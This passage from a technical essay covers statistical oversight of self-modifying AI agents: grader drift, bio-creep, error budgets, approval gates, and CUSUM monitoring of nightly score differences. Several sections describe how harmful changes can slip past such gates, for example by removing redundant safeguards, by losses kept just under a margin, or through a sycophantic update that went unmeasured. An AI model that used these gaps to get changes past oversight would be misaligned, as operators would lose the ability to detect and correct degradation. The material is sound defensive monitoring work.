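Thresholdout and the Ladder could both protect the tests that an agent uses to choose its changes, but neither suits the nightly monitor. In the experiment, Thresholdout's answers could be off by 4 points, which is more than the score falls in six months of the slide. Taken literally, Thresholdout's proof would require about 190 million holdout tasks to keep 3,650 answers accurate to within 1 point, although Dwork and colleagues do not intend its constants for practical use. The Ladder reports only the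 best score so far, so it can never show a decline.

Fresh tasks avoid the problem but are expensive. The running example needs 584,000 of them a year and nearly 1.2 million runs, since each task runs on both versions. At an assumed 50 cents a run, that is about $580,000, not counting the cost of writing and checking the tasks. Recent user requests and project histories can supply many of the tasks, but they should be newer than the base model's training data. Otherwise the agent may solve a task from memory even after its code and prompts have gotten worse, which hides the degradation. In one example of such recall, Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers already accepted or rejected, and it named the first author correctly in all 27 cases where it offered a name.

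A cheaper compromise is to reuse a pool of tasks and hide the results from the agent. Reused tasks become less reliable as a test only through information that reaches the process choosing the changes, and an occasional alarm reveals very little. Dwork and colleagues prove a version of this for a second algorithm, which gives only yes-or-no answers and limits the number of failures it reports. The drawback is that the data noise is the same every night, so averaging over nights reduces only the prediction noise. With fresh tasks each night, averaging 30 nights reduces the standard error from 1 point to 0.18.

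### Noise from the test infrastructure

Failures in the machines, networks and software packages an agent depends on can look like failures of the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs of the same configurations on four tasks. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among genuine attempts at three of the tasks, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations.

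The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, attributes large swings in single-trial scores to infrastructure limits, such as rate limits at outside package registries that the grading scripts depended on. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

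Pairing cancels the effect of a disruption, such as an outage, only if the disruption affects both versions. If the current version runs at midnight and the reference version at three, an outage at one o'clock affects only the current version's results. It is safer to alternate between the versions task by task on the same type of machine. Using the same type of machine is particularly important when measuring speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that evidence of an improvement can change from one machine to another, especially when the improvement is close to zero.

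Operators should count infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers but should not simply discard timeouts, since a version that has become slower will have more of them. They can test the measurement setup by occasionally running the reference version against itself. The difference in scores should be near zero and vary by about as much as the standard error formula predicts. If it varies more, the infrastructure is adding noise that the formula leaves out.

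### Graders that change

Hidden tests can grade code, but many tasks produce text or designs that need judgement. Operators often use another language model to grade these, and that model can change too. Guo gave 20 models the same prompt to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated good enough to accept was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, and 53 points lower with a later Gemini model than with an earlier one. Running the same version again moved at most five of about two dozen papers across the acceptance threshold. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, and left the two Opus versions 79 points apart.

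A newer grader can be more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave a fixed set of research proposals to three pairs of successive open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the selections in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed the change.

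If the same grader scores both versions of the agent each night, a uniform shift in its scores cancels out, provided the operators have the reference version's output graded again each time instead of reusing old scores. This comparison doesn't protect against a new grader that ranks the work differently, since it may score one version's style higher. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score is worse still, because it shrinks the measured difference towards zero, hiding a real decline. Pass rates that depend on a cut-off score are also fragile. In one of Guo's samples, the two Opus versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

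The usual safeguard is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have already graded. The current grader rescores these items at regular intervals. The agent can't affect them, so any change in their scores must come from the grader. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on such items are enough to tell whether a new grader has shifted its scale, reordered the items or stopped distinguishing them. Operators can recalibrate a shifted scale, but they must rescore the work if the order has changed and reject a grader that no longer distinguishes good from bad.

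*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors anchor items continuously with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often you check it. In all 60 runs, this method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another and attributed the change to the grader. A more common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

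*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people because the cases it grades have changed. If users start asking for a new kind of work, last year's anchor items don't show how well the grader handles it, so people also have to grade some recent work.

### Estimating harm from logs

Operators could save money if they could work out the effect of a change from records of past runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. An agent carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox while a second model scored the risk of each action. The proposed changes were stricter gates that would block high-risk actions. The study counted the agent's violations of the sandbox's policy as harm.

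The method replays each recorded run up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently. If there is no such point, the recorded outcome stands. If the gate would have ended the run there, the log shows how much harm came before the stop, provided it recorded harm at each step. The difficult case is a gate that blocks an action and lets the agent try something else, because the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

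Zhao and colleagues examined two such gates using a log of 7,200 runs. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the evidence put harm at 25% or less and task success at 37% or more. The log alone could not settle either case:

| | Log alone | Reruns from saved states | Live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1: share of runs with harm | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
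| Gate 2: share of runs with harm | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

For the second column, they restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and ran only the remainder of the run. This led to the same decisions as live testing. Not counting the calls used to produce the original log, it took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to settle both cases. The shortcut of treating each refusal as the end of the run would have led them to approve gate 1 wrongly.

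Saved states have to include everything that affects the agent. When one agent took over a workspace from another, harm was 17.8% in tests from a clean start, about 11.8% in tests from the actual handover state, and 11.5% in live runs. The agent also must not know about the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the prompt, the agent abandoned more tasks than the replay had predicted.

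Replay did not work for a new base model, which departed from the record in all 99 runs. A rewritten prompt or memory is probably more like a new model than like a stricter gate, because it can change the agent's first step. Even reruns from saved states are too imprecise to measure very small effects. They underestimated live harm in all four comparisons, by less than one percentage point, but the running example takes 50 days to lose that much. Reruns can help with a decision about one large change, but measuring the accumulated effect of hundreds of small ones still requires running both versions.

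## Approving changes without letting the standard slip

Operators who can measure the difference between two versions still need a rule for which changes to keep. Requiring proof that every change helps would block nearly every change in the running example, because a gain of 0.002 points is as hard to confirm as a loss of the same size. Many changes also have another purpose, such as cutting costs or supporting a new tool, and only have to avoid making the agent noticeably worse. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an existing one but no more effective, and they have a type of test for it.

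### Non-inferiority tests and bio-creep

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the new version is worse than its comparator by at least a fixed amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*. Operators approve the new version only if the results make that assumption implausible, which means the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference (new minus comparator) must lie above minus the margin. Because operators need evidence that a change is acceptable, very few changes pass on a small, noisy sample, whereas almost any change would pass an ordinary test for harm on the same sample.

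Suppose the margin is 1 point and the operators accept a 5% risk of approving a version that is 1 point worse. With one night's 1,600 tasks, the new version has to score about 0.6 points higher than its comparator to pass, and a version exactly as good passes only 26% of the time. With 9,900 paired tasks, about six nights' worth, an equally good version passes 80% of the time, and a version half a point worse passes about a third of the time.

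If each change is compared with the latest approved version, the margin resets after every approval. Thirty approvals in a row, each 1 point worse than the last, can lower the success rate from 80% to 50% without breaking the rule. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *bio-creep*. In the running example, the success rate would fall by 7.3 points in a year without any change coming near the margin.

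If each new version is compared with the frozen reference version, the same margin limits the total loss to 1 point. The test also becomes practical, because it measures the combined effect of all the changes since that version.

### Which earlier version to compare with

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this choice by simulating software that decides whether a patient has a disease. The paper tracks the software's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version is acceptable compared with another version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The paper counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version.

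In the first simulation, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures swapping each time. Every proposal is acceptable compared with the version before it, but accepting any two in a row lowers both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

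| New version compared with | Steady decline: final specificity / sensitivity | Bad approvals | Ups and downs: final specificity / sensitivity | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no updates allowed) | 78.7% / 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% | 0 |
| Latest version | 71.9% / 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% / 80.1% | 0.02 |
| First version | 77.8% / 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% / 74.9% | 6.30 |
| All approved versions | 78.1% / 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% / 79.9% | 0 |
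| All approved versions, with benchmarks | 78.2% / 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% / 79.9% | 0 |

The bad approvals are the average number in the worst stretch of 15 rounds, over 50 runs of each simulation.

Comparing with the latest version produced bio-creep. It approved about nine updates in 200 rounds, and both measures ended about 7 points below the original, more than the margin was meant to allow. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss, but in the second simulation it approved about 42 updates, many of them downgrades, and finished 5 points behind the other policies. This happened because once the software had improved by 10 points, a new version could lose most of that gain and still look acceptable compared with the first.

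The last two policies avoid both problems by testing each proposal against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, they need no correction for multiple comparisons. The policy with benchmarks also keeps a list of approved versions that have each proved better than the previous entry. It allows more bad approvals when the list is growing, so a developer who delivers real improvements gets more chances.

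This protection slows down good changes. In a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, the two strict policies averaged 75% to 76% over 20 rounds, while comparing each proposal with the latest version averaged 77% and approving everything averaged 79%. The error limits depend on the versions keeping roughly the same ranking over time. When a version could be better in one period and worse in the next, the strict policy averaged 2.5 points lower than making no updates.

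Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, proved similar results for agents that edit themselves. Their rule accepts a change if it raises the average score by a set amount and no category of task falls more than a tolerance below an *anchor*. If the anchor is the current version's score, a category can fall by ten times the tolerance over ten approvals. If the anchor is the starting score or the best score so far, a category can't fall below it by more than the tolerance plus twice the measurement error, however many changes the agent makes.

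They also simulated agents whose gains in some categories tended to cause losses in others. With the current version as anchor, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs. This happened in under 1% of runs with the other two anchors. The starting anchor had the weakness that Feng and colleagues found, and in up to 66% of runs some category fell more than 20 points below its best score. Using the best score as anchor cut this to at most 2%, but that anchor also gave the smallest overall gains because the agent could never trade away an improvement.

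In a separate experiment, a small language model rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of puzzle. Approval rules that checked only the average score let the score on one kind of puzzle fall by more than 20 points in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average was above its starting value each time. None of those losses was still visible in the final prompt, so operators who test only the last version can miss harm that users have already experienced. The experiment could not show whether losses add up when each change is compared with the current version, because those runs accepted only about four changes each.

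### The FDA's rules for planned changes

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which until then had approved only "locked" algorithms. Under the proposal, a company would submit a list of expected changes and a protocol for checking them, and could then make those changes without further review. The FDA did not specify what the protocol should contain.

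Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which calls such a filing a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Companies propose their own acceptance criteria, which the FDA reviews.

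The law also guards against one form of bio-creep. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved.

### Spending one error budget over an endless series

Choosing the right comparator does not help much if the agent can keep submitting versions. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a version that is a full margin worse, an agent that submits ten such versions a day will have one approved about every two days. Operators can limit this by setting a *statistical error budget*, the total probability of wrong approvals they allow over a whole series of tests, with each test using part of it.

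When operators know all the tests in advance, they can set the error rates to add up to the budget. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. The experiment's plan, written before the agent's first night of work, fixed the statistical tests, whose combined error rate was at most 10.2%. In the test the paper reports, with 48 runs per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the unchanged agent completed 41.6%.

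An agent that never stops changing needs an endless series of error rates with a finite sum. One such series is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to π²/6. If test number j gets an error rate of

6α/(π²j²)

then the total never exceeds α, however many tests there are. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%.

Later tests therefore need more tasks, but the number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose the operators of the running example freeze the agent's work once a week and test the whole batch of 70 changes against the reference version. Their nightly runs provide 11,200 paired tasks a week. To approve a batch that is as good as the reference version 80% of the time, they need:

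| Week | Error rate | Paired tasks, 1-point margin | Paired tasks, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 11,800 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 29,200 | 7,300 |
| 52 | 0.001% | 41,300 | 10,300 |
| 520 | 0.00001% | 58,000 | 14,500 |

With a 2-point margin, the existing runs are enough for the whole first year. If the tasks represent real use, the chance of ever approving a version more than 2 points below the reference is at most 5%. But every batch waits a week before it takes effect, and the operators may reject up to a fifth of harmless batches. If every batch loses 0.14 points, as in the running example, the total loss reaches 1 point after about seven weeks. By then, fewer than a third of new batches pass, so the decline slows well before it reaches the margin.

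Another approach, *alpha-investing*, lets the budget refill. Each test uses some of the allowed error (statisticians call it alpha), and certain events restore it. The policy that compares with all approved versions does this. Feng and colleagues set its budget at 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 rounds, and a test's share becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Later tests keep a reasonable chance of approving good changes, but there is no lifetime limit on bad approvals, and the policy permits roughly one every 75 rounds over the long run. The policy with benchmarks also regains budget when an improvement is proven. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals in general, because a developer could collect rewards by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. This does not work with benchmarks, since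 each one has to prove better than the last.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, combines a fixed reference version, a shrinking error rate and a check on the grader in a framework called Evidence-Governed Evolution. It handles a proposed version in five steps:

1. Freeze the version, so that the agent cannot adapt it to the test.
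2. Draw fresh tasks that played no part in creating it, and run it alongside its comparators.
3. Draw a second fresh sample and score it with both the usual grader and a more trusted procedure, such as an automatic check or a panel of human reviewers. This shows how much the usual grader exaggerates the new version's advantage.
4. Subtract that exaggeration from the measured difference, along with allowances for sampling error in both samples.
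5. Approve the version if the result shows a worthwhile gain over the current version on at least one main objective, and rules out a loss beyond the margin against the reference version on every protected capability.

An approved version must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on which tools it can use, and then handle a small share of the work before fully replacing the current version.

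The result of step 4 is a lower bound on the true difference:

d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

Here d is the average difference on n tasks, w is the grader's average exaggeration on m tasks, and e and c are the error rates allowed for the two samples. The calibration in step 3 must be repeated for every candidate, because a change in the agent's style can change how the grader scores it.

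If the total budget is α and each candidate has R tests, one per metric, then each test of candidate j gets e = c = 3α/(π²j²R). This is the jth term of the series above, divided equally between the two samples and among the metrics. The numbering never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback, so an agent cannot regain budget it has used by changing its approach.

#### Replacing the reference version

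The reference version eventually becomes obsolete, but replacing it carelessly brings bio-creep back, because later comparisons then leave out the loss that has already accumulated. Evidence-Governed Evolution requires a *bridge test* before the replacement, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh tasks. The test uses its own share of the error budget, and any loss it allows must be within a tolerance declared in advance.

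The total loss then has a limit, which takes two steps to prove. Call the successive reference versions A₀, A₁ and so on up to A_K, and write Q(A) for the true score of version A on one metric. The current version has passed its test against A_K with margin ε, and each new reference has passed its bridge test with tolerance ρ:

Q(A) − Q(A_K) ≥ −ε

Q(A_k+1) − Q(A_k) ≥ −ρ_k

Adding all these inequalities cancels the scores of the intermediate references and leaves

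Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K−1)

This holds with probability at least 1 − α. With a margin of 1 point and four replacements that may each lose half a point, the agent can end up at most 3 points below where it started. The operators can therefore set a *degradation budget*, the total loss they allow against the original reference version, and divide it among future replacements. Halving the tolerance at each replacement keeps the total finite however many replacements there are, but each halving quadruples the number of tasks the bridge test needs. The proof also assumes that the metrics and the mix of tasks stay the same. If users start asking for different kinds of work, losses from different periods can no longer be added together.

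#### Simulated results and sample sizes

Lonkar tested the rule in simulation, not on a real agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns contained ten candidates, about half of them 25-point improvements and half 10-point losses. The grader exaggerated the candidates' main scores by 0, 10 or 25 points. Evidence-Governed Evolution accepted no harmful candidate in any condition. Without the calibration step, it accepted at least one in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns when the exaggeration was 25 points.

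The rule missed many good candidates when the samples were small. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted between 53% and 76% of the very large improvements. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. The calibration sample also has to match the test conditions. When the grader exaggerated by 5 points in calibration and by 25 in the test, the rule accepted harmful candidates in every campaign.

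For a true effect that clears its threshold by 10 points, with three metrics and a 5% budget, each metric needs the following numbers of observations:

| Candidate number | Evaluation | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10 | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
| 100 | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

A 1-point gap needs a hundred times as many, or 8.5 million for the first candidate, which would take more than 14 years of nightly runs in the running example. The number is this high in large part because the formula allows for two versions that disagree on every task, whereas the versions in the running example agree on 84% of them. When hidden tests are used for grading and no calibration is needed, the standard sample-size formula gives about 19,000 paired tasks for the same error rate and 80% power. That is feasible for a weekly or monthly batch of changes,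 but not for ten separate changes a day.

Reusing tasks could further reduce the number needed. Hamm and Zhang prove that operators can use one hidden set for many decisions if the agent learns only whether each change passed. The set must be larger if more changes are accepted, but rejections add very little to the required size.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine and later gates

Other approval rules, or *gates*, require evidence that each change is an improvement. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better. Such proofs aren't feasible for systems with noisy results, so *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with statistical tests.

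The Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change only if a lower confidence bound on its gain over the current version is above zero. An error budget limits the probability of even one harmful acceptance over the whole run. The jth test gets a share of this budget proportional to 1/j. These shares shrink more slowly than 1/j², which helps later candidates, but they have no finite sum, so the operators must fix the number of rounds in advance. In a variant, only candidates that reach a final confirmation stage use any of the budget.

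On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, the gate accepted one of ten proposed training settings. That setting raised accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% across 30 training runs. On another benchmark, ImageNet-100, one of the settings the gate rejected had looked 2.9 points better in a quick screening but was 4 points worse in the confirmation stage, which used 12 longer runs.

#### Gates that use e-processes

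A test with a fixed sample size wastes runs on changes that are obviously good or bad. Many newer gates use e-processes, which let the operators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple one as a betting game. The stake starts at 1. It grows by half whenever only the new version solves a task, and halves whenever only the old version does. Tasks that both or neither solve have no effect. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight tasks that only the new version solves. If the new version is no better, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

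ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that edited their own prompts. When one large improvement was available among many useless edits, PACE accepted only that improvement. A rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. When no real improvement was available, that rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

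PACE's 5% limit applies to each change separately, so the expected number of wrong approvals grows with the number of attempts. PACE also misses modest gains. With these bets, the stake grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. In the running example, where the versions disagree on 16% of tasks, that requires an improvement of more than 4 points. Smaller bets would detect smaller gains but take longer.

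One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine also uses an e-process, but as Wu and colleagues describe it, the stake carries over from one candidate to the next without resetting. Evidence from a real improvement could therefore help a later harmful change pass. Their guarantee covers runs in which no candidate is better than the current version, but not runs that mix improvements with harmful changes. Resetting the stake for each candidate fixes the problem, provided a separate budget limits the total error.

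Strict control over a whole run can also stop all progress. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on three benchmarks with two language models, using five 30-round runs for each combination. One form of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all runs. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, so the permitted error grows as more changes are accepted. On average, 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.6% under a rule that accepted any change with a higher score. TRUST also had the largest average gain, 24.8 points.

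However, TRUST uses a non-inferiority margin of 10 points against the current version, so in principle three approvals could add up to a 30-point drop. In the experiments, the average drop from an earlier peak was at most 0.3 points in every setting. But bio-creep was unlikely in 30 rounds with large improvements available, and hundreds of tiny changes would test the rule much harder.

*SAGE* (2026) has a related weakness. It requires a statistically significant gain and caps the share of previously solved tasks that a change may break, but it counts a task as previously solved only if the current version solves it, so small losses can add up over successive changes. The cap does address a real problem, since changes kept for raising the score broke between 2.5% and 43% of the tasks the agent could already do, according to a *SAGE* finding cited by Hamm and Zhang.

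Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends the Statistical Gödel Machine in a system called SEA. Its error budget doesn't require a fixed number of rounds, and SEA records the budget spent at every decision. SEA also allows for the way an agent's changes alter the data used in later tests. Sengupta does not prove that the guarantees hold under this feedback and calls it an open conjecture. The live coding experiments left out the gate for changes to the harness because it took too long to run, so they don't show whether that gate works.

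*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* provides some evidence from longer sequences, using simulations with 200 proposals each. Harmful edits made up 6.1% of accepted changes under repeated ordinary testing and 0.008% under an e-process gate with an error budget.

The main gates differ in what they compare and in what their error limits cover:

| Gate | Comparator | Condition for approval | What the error limit covers |
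|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu and colleagues) | Current version | Proven gain | Any wrong approval in the run |
| PACE (ZayxShawn) | Current version | Proven gain | Each change separately |
| TRUST (Gao and colleagues) | Current version | Loss within the margin | The share of approvals that are bad |
| Evidence-Governed Evolution (Lonkar) | Current version for gains, reference version for losses | Proven gain, and losses within the margin | Any wrong approval, without end |
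| TAME with the best score as anchor (Hamm and Zhang) | Current version for the average, best score so far for each category | Average gain, and every category within tolerance | Any wrong estimate in the run |

### Harm that passes every gate

An approval gate can't protect anything its tests don't measure. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on tests that did not measure sycophancy, so a stricter error budget would not have stopped it. More subtly, if an agent has two safeguards against the same failure, removing one changes no test score, and the change passes the gate. The failure appears only when a later change removes the other safeguard.

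Weak gates often accept edits that have no effect. *Masked Erosion* (2026), which studies the loss of redundant safeguards, measured how often different gates accept such edits. A rule that accepted any edit with a higher score let through 40% of them, and one that required no loss on either half of the tasks and a gain on at least one let through 32%. A paired significance test let through only 1.3%, but at ten such edits a day, that would still be almost 50 a year.

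An agent can also become so complex that passing its tests no longer shows it has improved. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give the example of a program that fits curves to data and may keep adding terms to its equation. Each added term can improve the measured fit until the equation is flexible enough to match noise. They prove that learning stays reliable for any data only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the programs an agent can turn itself into, and they recommend capping complexity as well as testing for improvement. A cap is easy to define for an equation but much harder for an agent's prompts and memory.

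Error budgets also barely separate good changes from bad ones when the true effects are as small as in the running example, where a 1,600-task test accepts both at almost the same rate. If the agent proposes equal numbers of each, very close to half of the accepted changes will be harmful. A gate with a 5% limit blocks most of the harm only because it blocks nearly all changes, including the good ones.

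Testing whole batches against a reference version avoids this problem by limiting the total loss. It still permits any loss smaller than the margin, and a smaller margin requires many more tasks. An agent that stays 1.5 points below its reference version can pass a test with a 2-point margin at least some of the time, so detecting that loss requires a separate check.

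## Detecting a lasting drop with sequential tests

To catch losses that get past an approval gate, the operators can track the nightly difference between the current version and the reference version. In the running example, a version that is half a point worse than the reference still scores higher on 31% of nights. Evidence of such a loss builds up only over weeks, but the operators want to check it every night. *Sequential tests* allow this because their error rates account for repeated checking.

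### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single look at the data. Suppose that each night the operators average all the nightly differences so far and raise an alarm if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the two versions are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first night, 19% after ten nights and 32% after fifty. If the operators continue testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain, because random variation eventually carries the average past any fixed number of standard errors.

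The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

Averaging over the whole history also makes the test slow to detect a drop. Suppose the success rate drops by half a point after 200 healthy nights. Thirty nights later, the overall average has fallen by only 0.065 points, about one standard error. The average of the last 30 nights has fallen by half a point, or 2.7 standard errors. A good monitor therefore has to give less weight to the nights before the drop, even though the date of the drop is unknown.

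### The likelihood ratio and Wald's test

Sequential tests measure evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. Here it is the probability of tonight's result if the success rate has dropped by D, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. Taking logarithms lets the operators add up the evidence from different nights. If the nightly difference d (current version minus reference version) follows a normal distribution with standard error s, the logarithm of the ratio is

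−(D/s²)(d + D/2)

For a half-point drop and a standard error of 1 point, this is −0.5(d + 0.25). A difference of −0.25 points adds nothing because it is equally likely with or without the drop. A difference of −1.5 points adds 0.625 because it is e^0.625, or about 1.9, times as likely after the drop. The total falls by an average of 0.125 a night in a healthy system and rises by the same amount after the drop. Each night's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the trend takes a while to show.

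Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, adds up these contributions from the first night. The operators conclude that there is a drop if the total reaches an upper threshold, and no drop if it reaches a lower one. Setting the thresholds at plus and minus log(1/α) keeps the probability of each kind of error below α. With α at 5%, the thresholds are ±3.0 and the test takes about 24 nights on average, while a fixed-length test needs 44. No test with the same error probabilities has a shorter average length, whether or not there is a drop. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) credits the proof to Wald and Wolfowitz in 1948. The proof assumes that the nightly results are independent and all have the same distribution.

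Wald's test compares a system that is healthy throughout with one that was worse from the start, but the operators are looking for a drop that begins partway through. If they kept adding to the same total, 200 healthy nights would take it to about −25. After a drop, the total would need another 200 nights to get back to zero.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

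W(tonight) = max(0, W(last night) − (D/s²)(d + D/2))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Healthy nights can no longer build up a deficit, so a drop counts toward the alarm from the start.

Here are eight nights of the running example, with a half-point drop starting on night 5:

| Night | Difference d (points) | Contribution | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.525 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | +0.425 | 0.425 |
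| 3 | +0.3 | −0.275 | 0.150 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −0.575 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | +0.175 | 0.175 |
| 6 | −1.7 | +0.725 | 0.900 |
| 7 | +0.4 | −0.325 | 0.575 |
| 8 | −1.3 | +0.525 | 1.100 |

CUSUM requires the operators to store only one number, the running total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that this number equals the largest total they could get by starting the sum on any past night. Using CUSUM is therefore equivalent to trying every possible starting date and keeping the one that best supports a drop. When the alarm sounds, the most recent night with a total of zero gives a rough estimate of when the drop began, which narrows the search for the change that caused it.

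### False alarm interval and detection delay

Two averages describe how well a monitor works. The *false alarm interval*, which statisticians call the average run length, is the average time until an alarm when nothing is wrong. The *detection delay* is the average time from the start of a drop to the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both.

Monitors usually limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one, because CUSUM is practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually (*Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, 2011). A monitor can limit the total probability of a false alarm over an endless run, but then the longer the system has been running before the drop, the longer detection takes.

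Let m be the size of the drop in standard errors, here 0.5. The two averages are approximately:

False alarm interval = (2/m²)(e^h − h − 1)

Detection delay = (2/m²)(e^−h + h − 1)

Both formulas treat the total as moving continuously. In a healthy system it drifts by −m²/2 a night with a variance of m². If g(x) is the average time to an alarm starting from a total of x, then

(m²/2)(g″ − g′) = −1

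with g′(0) = 0 because of the reset and g(h) = 0 because the alarm sounds there. Solving for g(0) gives the false alarm interval, and reversing the drift gives the detection delay.

The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains the exponential growth. Each time the total leaves zero in a healthy system, it has a probability of at most e^−h of reaching h before it returns to zero, so a false alarm takes at least e^h attempts on average.

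For a false alarm every 1,000 nights, the formulas give a threshold of 4.87 and a delay of 31 nights. Real totals move in nightly jumps and usually overshoot the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold is enough. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports numerical solutions of the exact equations for this case, with a threshold of 4.29 and a delay of 30.6 nights. If operators used 4.87, they would have a false alarm about every 1,800 nights and a delay of about 35 nights.

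In those 31 nights the agent merges about 310 more changes. An alarm based on single bad nights would take far longer. To sound falsely once in 1,000 nights, it has to wait for a difference of −3.09 points, and after a half-point drop that takes 208 nights on average. The comparison depends on the size of the drop:

| Drop (points) | CUSUM delay (nights) | Single-night alarm delay (nights) |
|---|---|---|
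| 0.1 | 243 | 717 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 208 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 |

Each CUSUM in the table is set for the drop it has to detect, and both alarms have a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights. Raising that interval to 10,000 nights adds only 18 nights to CUSUM's delay in detecting a half-point drop.

### The sense in which CUSUM is optimal

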